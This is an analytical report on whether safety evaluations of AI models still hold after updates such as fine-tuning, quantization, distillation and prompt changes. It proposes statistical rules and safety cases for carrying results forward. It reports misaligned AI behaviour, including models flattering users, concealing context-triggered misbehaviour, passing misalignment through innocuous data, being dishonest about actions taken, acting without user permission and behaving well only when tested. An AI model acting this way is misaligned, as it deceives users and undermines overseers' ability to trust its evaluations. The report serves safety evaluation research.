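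In their control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They concluded that the model picks up an apparent intention behind the examples as well as their content. The affected models still usually refused openly harmful requests, so a model like this could have passed the chatbot company's check for forbidden content, which is mostly a test of refusals.

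Other groups have found the effect with different data and models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI produced it by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law, car maintenance and personal finance. Subtle errors, which are harder to catch when checking training data, led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested, including Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters.

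Researchers disagree about how often emergent misalignment occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes tests of 12 open models, in which only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently misaligned. In most cases the models mastered the task before they began to misbehave, so stopping the training early avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance. Betley and colleagues, who had earlier followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training, were more pessimistic about early stopping. Both results may be right, since they come from different models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points to an appendix of the 12-model study, in which early stopping removed the effect from one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

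There are also doubts about the measurements. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in the length of the training answers explained most of the effect when a handful of good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes considerably when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual test does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

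The 20 per cent figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to fine-tuning in general. But the effect is well established in some large models, and large models are what the leading developers sell. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from the model's internal activity on the test questions before the fine-tuning. With a reliable version of this method, developers might eventually know where to look for misalignment before they fine-tune a model.

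### Drift and negative flips

The experiments described so far involve training by outsiders, but in 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI itself offered in March and June. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) recounts that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

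Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The first version of the test contained only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. The 84 and 51 per cent come from a later version with both prime and composite numbers. If half the numbers are prime, a model can score about 51 per cent by giving the same answer every time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou themselves attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to.

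The reply is convincing about capability, but a customer's software that relied on the March version's habits could still fail in June, even if the model kept the underlying ability. An evaluation result can go out of date because the model has lost an ability or because its behaviour has changed, and a developer that has only ruled out the first still needs to check for the second.

A stable average can hide changes too. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on image classifiers, defines a negative flip as an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. If $P$ and $N$ are the shares of all items that flip in each direction, the change in accuracy is

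$$\Delta = P-N.$$

A nearly unchanged score after an update does not show that the model itself is nearly unchanged. A two-point improvement could mean that 12 per cent of the items got better and 10 per cent got worse, as easily as that 2 per cent got better and none got worse. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports rates of negative flips (items the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) above 60 per cent in the worst cases, and more negative flips when the average improvement was small.

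Some flips are only noise, because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Cacioli tried to allow for this by asking each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. For each question he divided the change in accuracy by an estimate of the measurement error, a method borrowed from clinical psychology:

$$\text{RCI}=\frac{p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}.$$

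A change counted as reliable if its value was above 1.96 or below −1.96. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent, with 15.3 per cent of questions getting reliably better and 12.7 per cent reliably worse. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The paper gives two inconsistent counts for this pair, which imply that either 10 or 14 per cent of questions got worse. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law.

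Some of the changes described as reliable may be due to chance. For Llama, a question counted as reliably changed if the number of correct answers out of ten differed by at least two. If a model has a 65 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers from the same model will differ by that much nearly half the time. But around 70 per cent of the changed Llama questions differed by four or more correct answers, which happens by chance far less often, so much of the change is probably real. The Llama pair is the better guide to incremental updates because Qwen 3 also has a new base model.

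Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict which answers will change from right to wrong after an update (negative flips). They studied six pairs of open models on six benchmarks. The signals included the new model's confidence and how far its answer probabilities had moved from the old model's. Different signals worked for different tasks and updates, and none worked for all of them. In three trials they sent the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model, but only one trial produced a clear net gain. For now, the dependable way to find negative flips is to run the test on both versions.

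These benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and programming, but safeguards can also change in ways that a total score doesn't show. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updated models that become vulnerable to attacks on particular inputs that the old version withstood. If 2 of the chatbot company's 100 known jailbreaks worked before the May update and 2 work after it, they may not be the same 2, so attackers may be able to use a jailbreak that previously failed.

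### Quantization and distillation

Quantization's effect on safety is hard to predict, even though it should be the mildest way of producing new weights, since the developer only rounds the old ones. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that quantization usually but not always weakens safety. It can make a model refuse more or less often, and storing each weight in 4 bits sometimes preserves trustworthiness better than coarser rounding.

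General ability is a poor guide to safety, because a compressed model can keep most of its quality and still have considerable vulnerabilities (*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, 2026). Any disturbance to the weights will alter some answers, so *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares quantization with other disturbances of matched size. Without such a comparison, a developer cannot tell whether quantization weakens refusals in particular or makes the model slightly worse at everything.

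Distillation can pass misalignment from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In an experiment from *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026), researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure-code data, then had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or 911. A second model trained on the remaining sequences still became misaligned.

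No reader could have found anything wrong with that training data. The effect depends on the two models having the same or a closely matched base model, so it may not arise when a developer distils a large model into a small one with a different base. It is more relevant when a developer trains the next version of a model on the current version's outputs, since the two versions share a base. An untested fault in the older version could then pass to its successor through data that looks harmless.

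### The same weights with new instructions

A developer can also change a model's behaviour through the system prompt, without changing its weights. Qi and colleagues found this by accident. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to 1.8, 4.5 or 5.5 per cent of the same harmful instructions, and they attribute the difference to the system prompts used with each fine-tuning dataset. The rates are all low, but the highest is about three times the lowest.

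The best-known public example is Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds the bot, which had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. These included instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. xAI said the underlying language model played no part.

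Outsiders can't check that account, and the model must already have been capable of producing such messages. But if the account is right, no trigger based on new weights, training computation or benchmark scores would have required a test of the change. A capability evaluation from the week before would still have been accurate, but a behaviour evaluation from the same week would not have described how the chatbot behaved during the 16 hours the change was in place.

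### Developers' own updates

Developers can fairly object that few of these experiments resemble their own training. Most researchers trained a finished model on one narrow dataset, without the safety examples that developers mix into post-training. DeepSeek, for instance, trained a separate model to reward safe answers, using 106,000 prompts with replies labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It also included general preference rewards in the last part of its reinforcement learning. Developers can also compare many checkpoints and discard the bad ones. On this view, Qi and colleagues showed what happens when customers fine-tune a model carelessly, but we can infer little from their results about GPT-4o's next version.

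The objection is right about the largest increases, since a competent developer would notice an update that raised harmful answers from 2 to 89 per cent. It is less persuasive about smaller or less visible changes, because adding safety data has only partly worked. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca dataset, the share of worst-rated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8 to 21.8 per cent, still well above the original model's 5.5 per cent. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1 per cent, so adding more didn't help. They point out that the original model had been through reinforcement learning, which is more thorough than their remedy, and that a developer would use both.

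More troublingly, safety data may hide a problem from the tests. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of the insecure-code examples and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers was below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when nine-tenths of the data was insecure code. When the researchers used a system prompt to ask for answers formatted as Python code, which resembles the training data, the rates rose to 22.3 and 31.2 per cent, even though only a fifth of the data was insecure.

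Training GPT-4o on recipes had a similar result. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes containing poison, and the rest were harmless. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the user was bored on a road trip. In a third experiment, training on 10,000 good conversations after the bad training restored clean results on the standard questions, but the model still misbehaved when prompts contained cues from programming.

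The results from Dubiński and colleagues weaken the argument that developers' safety data solves the problem. The researchers call their experiments small-scale and artificial, and the remedies did reduce misbehaviour as well as conceal it. They also report that researchers at Anthropic found context-dependent misalignment in a model that was later trained on human feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI's own post-training, with all the company's usual data, made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic.

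Developers could settle much of this by publishing results from their own updates. The most useful record would cover several consecutive updates, including uneventful ones, using the same tests and judge for each version. It would report flips in both directions as well as averages, and include prompts that resemble the new training data, because standard questions can miss behaviour that the data introduced. The developer would also train at least one update twice with different random starting conditions, to show how much two supposedly identical versions differ.

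A short record of harmless updates would not be enough to show that serious damage is rare. Suppose each update independently has the same chance of causing such damage. After five harmless updates in a row, about a year's worth for GPT-4o, a developer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that this chance is no higher than 45 per cent. Bringing that limit below 5 per cent would take 59 harmless updates in a row, all tested well enough to detect the damage. No single product has had that many major updates, so developers would probably have to pool their results. They would also have to include minor updates, which may be safer than major ones, in which case including them would make major updates look safer than they are.

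### Which results tend to survive

| Change | What tends to survive | What often changes | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for a particular skill | Scores in unrelated subjects | The trained skill, sometimes as much as from 5 to 20 times the computation | Firm that large gains are possible, rough on their size |
| Reasoning training on the same base model | Creative writing and a few other skills | Mathematics, programming and science | Firm, with one well-documented case and several estimates |
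| Harmless fine-tuning without safety data | Refusals in some models, after longer training | Refusals early in training or in another language | Firm that losses occur, mixed on how long they last |
| Narrow fine-tuning on bad examples | Refusals of openly harmful requests | Answers to unrelated questions | Firm for some large models, disputed for models in general |
| A new version in the same model family | The average score, or a slightly better one | Individual answers, in both directions | Moderate for small open models, thin for the largest commercial ones |
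| Quantization | Most general ability | Refusals, which may weaken or strengthen | Mixed |
| Distillation between models with the same base | Traits of the older model, including unwanted ones | The newer model's own behaviour | One striking line of experiments with deliberately misaligned models |
| A new system prompt | Knowledge and skills stored in the weights | Tone, refusals and other behaviour | Firm that large changes are possible |
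| A developer's own post-training with safety data | Unknown, though the worst losses of refusals are unlikely | Habits such as flattery, and possibly behaviour that standard tests miss | Weak, because developers publish few before-and-after results |

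## Conditions for carrying an evaluation result forward

The hospital asked the chatbot company whether its March test results still held for the model on sale in June. The company can't answer from research on fine-tuning alone, because some small training changes leave a model's safety intact and others damage it, so it needs an argument about its own May update. The rule below for judging such an argument builds on the earlier definitions of headroom and capability. The rule and its accompanying four claims, six conditions and worked figures are original to this report and are not any developer's official standard. The statistical methods are textbook ones.

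### Headroom and the size of the update

Let $p_0$ be the reference version's score on a test where higher scores mean more danger, and let $T$ be the score at which the safety decision would change. OpenAI calls such levels "indicative thresholds" in its automated capability tests. The headroom is $T-p_0$. An update that changes the true score by $\Delta$ leaves the decision the same as long as $\Delta$ is smaller than the headroom.

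The developer can't observe $\Delta$ without testing the new version. It therefore needs an upper bound $B$, a number that it has good reason to believe $\Delta$ does not exceed. The old result carries forward only if

$$B < T-p_0.$$

A developer can meet this condition without proving that the update changed nothing, as long as any rise in the score is smaller than the headroom, meaning the gap between the earlier score and the limit. A ten-point rise keeps a model under the limit if it had 30 points of headroom, but puts it over if it had only 5. So calling an update small is of little use until someone compares the change with the headroom.

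The real headroom is usually smaller than the measured headroom. In March the company's experts got the model to complete 20 per cent of the laboratory tasks, against a limit of 50 per cent. If there were 100 tasks, the true rate could be about 27 per cent because of sampling error alone. If better prompts or extra training could have added another 10 points, the model may already have been at 37 per cent, which would leave 13 points of headroom for the update instead of 30.

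Sometimes the nature of a change is enough to bound its effect, as when a developer corrects a typo in the system prompt. A record of earlier updates also helps. If a developer has measured the effects of its last $n$ updates and the next one is of the same kind, the chance that it causes a bigger rise than any of them is $1/(n+1)$. That chance is one in six with five earlier updates and one in twenty with 19.

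A short test of the new version usually bounds the change better than either. The developer uses it to show that little has changed, and carries forward only the results that are slow and expensive to obtain, such as those from expert red-teaming.

### Four claims that an old result may support

The rule gives different answers for different claims, even if the update is the same.

The company can defend the claim that the May update is below a dangerous capability threshold if training for tone adds fewer than 13 points to the model's score on the laboratory tasks. That is plausible, and an automated run of the same tasks would make it more so. The same argument would fail for a model that had scored 46 per cent in March, 4 points below the threshold, because nobody can predict the effect of training that precisely.

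A developer can also treat a model as above the threshold instead of trying to show that it is below. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI applied its safeguards for models classed as High to ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Coulton (2025) reported in an OpenAI publication that December that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving Astra models because it had determined that they may have Critical cyber capability.

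The decision to apply safeguards carries forward safely until the model approaches the next threshold, because the developer already acts as if the score has passed $T$. If an update makes the model less capable, the developer may keep precautions it no longer needs, but this doesn't increase the danger. However, only the decision carries forward, and the safeguards still have to work on the new version.

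The claim that safeguards work is much harder to carry forward. OpenAI chooses a measure of effectiveness and a minimum level for each safeguard, so the headroom rule applies here too. But acceptable failure rates are low, which leaves little headroom, and attackers look for new methods after the test.

Some safeguards can weaken while others improve between related models, as happened with ChatGPT agent and Operator o3, an earlier web agent also from the o3 family. OpenAI found that Operator o3 refused 98 per cent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, while ChatGPT agent refused 89 per cent. ChatGPT agent was also worse at resisting attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak sensitive data (67 per cent against 75), but better at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages (95 per cent against 89). Relying on the older agent's results would therefore have meant overestimating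 two of the newer agent's safeguards and underestimating the third.

External safeguards carry forward better than trained refusals. An update that changes the model's tone doesn't affect a list of approved customers, and it should have little effect on a filter that checks users' requests. But a filter that checks the model's answers may miss dangerous content if the new version words it differently.

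The claim that a model does not misbehave is the hardest of the four to carry forward. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and more often went ahead without asking the user for permission. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so its evaluation results were about as recent as such results get, but OpenAI discovered the regressions by testing the successor.

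The limit for serious misbehaviour is close to zero, which leaves almost no margin for an increase after an update. The updated model can also misbehave in ways the old test didn't cover. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which would make even the original result doubtful.

### Six conditions

A developer will usually be able to defend a bound if

- the new version has the same base model;
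- the developer knows what the extra training contained, and its content was limited;
- users have the same access, and the model has the same tools;
- the headroom is ample;
- the test would reveal the change that people fear;
- the developer compares every version with one fixed, fully evaluated reference version.

A developer's record of earlier updates is nearly useless when the base model is new, because pre-training can alter every ability at once. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, for example, many results flipped in both directions. An update that keeps the same base can still change the model substantially, as DeepSeek's reasoning training showed.

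The developer has to know the training data because the amount of training poorly predicts its effect. A developer that cannot tell what a dataset might teach a model has no basis for putting a bound on that effect. The number sequences that passed misalignment from one model to another would fail this condition.

New tools can change a model's score more than new weights do. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o3 answered 54 per cent correctly without web access, according to the GPT-5 system card, and 95 per cent with browsing, according to the ChatGPT agent card. A developer that tested the model offline and then connected it to the web could not carry the offline score forward. The same applies when a developer turns on a feature it had switched off for safety. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory because attackers might have used it to extract data, but wrote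 that it might revisit this decision. The launch tests would not cover an agent with memory, even if its weights were identical.

Ample headroom protects a developer that has misjudged one of the other conditions. In the earlier example of two untested updates, the old decision was still right after the larger rise in May but not after the smaller one in September, because only 12 points of headroom were left and the company thought it still had 30.

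The last two conditions concern how many samples the comparison needs, how hard the questions should be and which version the developer uses as the reference.

### How many samples a comparison needs

Suppose a developer measures a failure rate, such as the share of conversations in which the model flatters the user, on both the reference version and the update. Let $p$ be the rate and $\delta$ the rise it wants to rule out. If the update has not really changed the rate, each version needs about

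$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

samples. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on how often the developer is willing to be wrong. With a one-sided error of 5 per cent, an update that really raises the rate by $\delta$ passes one time in twenty. With a power of 80 per cent, an update that changes nothing passes four times in five. The values are then 1.645 and 0.842, and the squared sum is about 6.18.

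| Failure rate of the reference version | Rate to rule out | Samples for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 235 |
| 5% | 7% | 1,470 |
| 5% | 5.5% | 23,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,220 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 124,000 |

To rule out a doubling, the developer needs enough samples to expect about 12 failures from each version, however rare failures are, so the last row needs a hundred times as many samples as the row above it. Rare failures still matter for a popular product. At ten million conversations a day, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent means a thousand more failures daily.

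Automated tests can reach these sample sizes, but studies of people rarely can. If 75 people worked with each version and 30 per cent of each group succeeded at a dangerous task, the study could rule out only rises of about 19 percentage points or more. A developer that wants to carry such a result forward will mostly have to rely on the result's headroom and on cheaper tests of related skills.

These figures are for one type of failure, but OpenAI's harder test of forbidden content, described below, covers eleven categories. If a developer required an update to pass in every category, and an unchanged model had an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each one, it would pass all eleven only 9 per cent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 per cent at a failure rate of 1 per cent would take about 2,700 samples per version in each category, instead of 1,220.

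Developers can reduce the amount of testing needed by giving both versions the same prompts, which removes much of the variation between prompts from the comparison. If the failure rate is 5 per cent, and only 1.5 per cent of prompts change from pass to fail and another 1.5 per cent from fail to pass, about 460 shared prompts are enough to rule out a rise to 7 per cent. Developers can also search for prompts that are likely to cause trouble. OpenAI's LASER method uses simple classifiers together with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for safety evaluations. A sample chosen this way finds more failures, but its failure rate does not represent the rate in ordinary use unless the developer corrects for the selection.

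These calculations ignore what a developer already knows from past updates. If only one in twenty of its updates has doubled the failure rate, a new update starts with a 5 per cent chance of having done so. If the update then passes the test with 1,220 samples, combining the two kinds of evidence lowers that chance to about 0.3 per cent. A developer with a good record could therefore use a smaller test, but it can only build that record by testing its updates.

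### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

Developers often test two versions and report no statistically significant difference. An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the versions are the same. If the sample is small, the result will usually not be significant, whether or not the versions differ.

Suppose an update doubles a failure rate from 1 to 2 per cent and the developer tries 200 prompts on each version. A standard significance test at the 5 per cent level will miss the change well over 80 per cent of the time. The developer could then truthfully report no significant difference, and a customer could easily conclude that the update was safe. Using fewer prompts would make this result even more likely, which gives the developer an incentive to test less.

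To show that two versions are similar enough, the developer has to state in advance the largest rise in the evaluation result it would accept. The update passes only if the data rule out a larger rise. With a small sample the update fails, because the range of possible differences is too wide.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack. One completed 3 of 10 runs and the other 6 of 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a two-sided $p$ value of about 0.37. If the checkpoints were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

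By the usual convention the difference is not significant, but the data are consistent with the second checkpoint being anywhere from about 12 points worse to about 60 points better. A developer that had tested the first and released the second could not use these runs to claim that the old result still held. To rule out a 10-point rise from a rate of 30 per cent, it would need about 260 runs of each version. The comparison is also valid only if both checkpoints had the same tools, time and computing budget on an identical network, and the two scores are not evidence that they did. If any of these differed, the test conditions could explain part of the difference in scores.

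In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's fast model did worse than GPT-4o in several categories of forbidden content. It described the declines in three categories, including threatening harassment, as not statistically significant and attributed them to "natural noise". Noise may well be the explanation, but a non-significant result cannot show that. Reporting the largest decline consistent with the data would have been more useful. OpenAI was more careful about the significant declines. Its researchers read the offending answers in one category and judged them low in severity, and the company promised improvements.

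Confidence intervals can also mislead, particularly when the success rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. For its capability tests of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results. It warned that the method can give intervals that are too narrow near these extremes when a model has made few attempts. If a model succeeds in all ten of its attempts, every new sample also contains ten successes, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. An exact calculation gives a 95 per cent lower bound of about 74 per cent for the true success rate.

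### Tests that are too easy

A large sample is of little use for detecting a change if the questions are too easy. OpenAI's standard test for disallowed content checks whether a model produces material such as hateful text or advice on crime. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent scored perfectly in six of eight categories and 98.8 and 99.6 per cent in the other two. It called the test saturated, said that it "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes", and planned to stop publishing it.

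A perfect score leaves no room for improvement, but in principle it leaves plenty of room to get worse. Saturated tests miss declines because a model has to deteriorate a great deal before it fails such easy prompts. A formula from educational testing makes this clearer. Let $\theta$ be a model's resistance to harmful requests and $b$ the difficulty of a prompt. The chance of a safe answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

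On an easy prompt, with $\theta-b=6$, the model answers safely 99.8 per cent of the time. An update that lowers its resistance $\theta$ by 1 reduces this rate only to 99.3 per cent. On a hard prompt, with $\theta-b=1.5$, the same update reduces the rate from 82 to 62 per cent. The developer would need about 1,700 easy prompts per version to rule out this change, but only about 50 hard ones.

In OpenAI's results, ChatGPT agent and o3 performed equally well on the standard test, which was saturated. On a harder set of long conversations resembling real use, ChatGPT agent gave acceptable answers about threatening harassment 80.3 per cent of the time and o3 67.2 per cent, a difference of 13 points that the standard test did not show. ChatGPT agent, the newer model, was better in this case, but the standard test could also have missed a decline of the same size.

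The chatbot company's May check for forbidden content may have had this weakness. Passing it would not show that refusals were as strong as in March unless the check included prompts that the March model had sometimes failed.

### Small allowances that add up

An update can pass a good comparison and still contribute to a serious decline. Suppose the company lets each update increase the rate of flattery by up to 0.5 percentage points over its predecessor. After ten updates, the rate may have risen from 5 to 10 per cent, although every update met the rule. In general, $k$ updates that are each allowed an increase of $\delta$ can raise the rate by up to $k\delta$.

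If increases and decreases of half a point were equally likely and independent, they would partly cancel out, and the typical change after ten updates would be about 1.6 points. But a company that keeps training its model to please users may push the rate in the same direction each time. Smaller rises also take more conversations to rule out. Ruling out a rise from 5 to 5.5 per cent takes 23,500 conversations per version, so a company with a limited budget will be tempted to allow larger rises, which add up faster.

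If the company compares every update with the March model instead, the allowance applies to the total change. Once flattery has reached 5.5 per cent, the allowance permits no further increase in the next update. The company can adopt a new reference version when it does another full evaluation, but it should decide openly whether the higher rate is acceptable, because otherwise the new reference makes the old drift permanent.

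Developers don't always compare a new model with the one it replaces. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported that the fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on hateful threats, but noted that o4-mini performed similarly. The fast model replaced GPT-4o, not o4-mini, so the result is still a decline even if another available model is just as bad.

The test also has to stay the same, including how it is graded. OpenAI made its automatic grader stricter before it evaluated ChatGPT agent in several languages. It estimated that the older deep research model would have scored about 3 per cent lower under the new grader, but left the old figures unadjusted. It disclosed this, so readers could allow for the difference. It is better to rerun the reference version whenever the grader changes, but the developer can do this only if it has kept the old weights and settings.

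### Writing the argument down

A developer can turn all this into a safety case, a method already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Other definitions tie the argument to particular circumstances. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) refers to safe deployment "in a given context", and AISI refers to a particular training or deployment setting.

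*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments and the scope within which the case holds. The scope matters for updates because it limits which versions of the system the case covers. A developer that defines the scope as "the March weights, without web access" has to extend the case before it releases different weights or adds web access. A scope of "our chatbot" is too vague to show when the case stops applying.

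Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. The first corresponds to the claim that a model is below the threshold, the second to the claim that safeguards hold, and the third to the claim that the model doesn't misbehave. A developer that treats a model as above the threshold gives up the argument from inability and has to rely on one of the others. Because this choice is not itself a safety argument, it is easy to carry forward but leaves much still to prove.

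For the May update, the chatbot company's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the limit for laboratory work | The March score of 20 per cent, a review of the training data and an automated rerun of the tasks | A rerun score above 30 per cent, a better elicitation method, or access to new scientific tools |
| The request filter works | The March attacks on the filter, which has not changed | A change to the filter, or a new way round it |
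| Refusals resist jailbreaks | A new test on the May weights | A higher success rate than the company has agreed to accept, or further training |
| The model does not flatter users much more than in March | 1,470 conversations with each version | Data that cannot rule out a rise to 7 per cent, or further training |

The company can carry forward most of the evidence in the first row and all of it in the second, but must do new work for the other two rows. A new jailbreak or a better method for drawing out a model's abilities can make an old result obsolete even if the developer has not updated the model. In a dynamic safety case, the developer monitors indicators linked to each claim and revises the argument when one of them crosses a set limit.

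OpenAI has begun to adopt the method for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI follows a prepared plan to pause all related runs.

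That last rule is close to what an evaluation of an update needs, because it requires the developer to act on doubts about the argument before any harm occurs. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. They would apply to further reinforcement learning of a frontier model, but apparently not to a new system prompt or a quantized version.

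Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully implemented the guidelines, but that they still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, and the same concern applies to any list of invalidating events, because a developer can list only the events it has thought of. Before 2025, few developers would have listed training on insecure code as something that invalidated their results on unrelated questions. A written case gives critics specific claims to dispute, but the developer still has to run some tests that look for changes it doesn't expect.

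By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside its staged safety reviews, in which it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An update to a released model can change its capabilities and access, so OpenAI would have to reopen the review whenever either changes.

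## Lighter tests, monitoring and rollback in place of full re-evaluation

A full safety review of every update would take more time than developers usually allow. For a routine update, they run quicker tests, release the new version to some users, monitor it and restore the old version if problems appear. OpenAI has described this process in detail because an April 2025 update to GPT-4o went through it and still had serious problems.

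### From candidate to release

According to OpenAI, an update to ChatGPT at that time began as many small adjustments to the training process. Staff tested these separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated that model as a candidate for release.

OpenAI first ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. Experienced staff also talked to each candidate model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but mainly to track its progress. It tested for severe risks only in models that might be at the frontier, and red-teamed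 only those models and risky new products.

OpenAI ran an A/B test on each candidate that reached this stage, giving the new version to a small group of users, leaving the rest on the old one and comparing the two groups. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred and how much they used the product.

In a staged rollout, the developer raises the share of users on the new version in steps while monitoring complaints and usage. It can roll back by returning everyone to the previous version. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added automated checks for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model has tools. These checks use significant computing power, but they examine what the model does, so they can find problems that no user has complained about.

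### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. In the April update, OpenAI changed its use of feedback, the model's memory and the freshness of the training data. The changes included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The resulting model flattered its users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

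Suppose, for example, that the main signal supplies 60 per cent of the total reward and holds flattery down as long as it supplies at least 45 per cent. Three changes each take away 10 points. Any one of them leaves the signal at 50 per cent, which is enough, but all three together leave it at 30, which is too low. Staff who test the changes one at a time will approve all three. They can't test every combination, because ten changes can combine in more than a thousand ways, but they only need to test the one they intend to release. OpenAI did test the combination it released, and the problem was with the tests it used.

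| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Skills, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse, and some high-stakes questions | No obstacle to release |
| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
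| Sycophancy evaluation | Flattery and excessive agreement | Not part of the process |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not turned any of this into a test that a release had to pass. It hadn't asked its hands-on testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust good results from automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call". Willison thought it was the biggest mistake of all.

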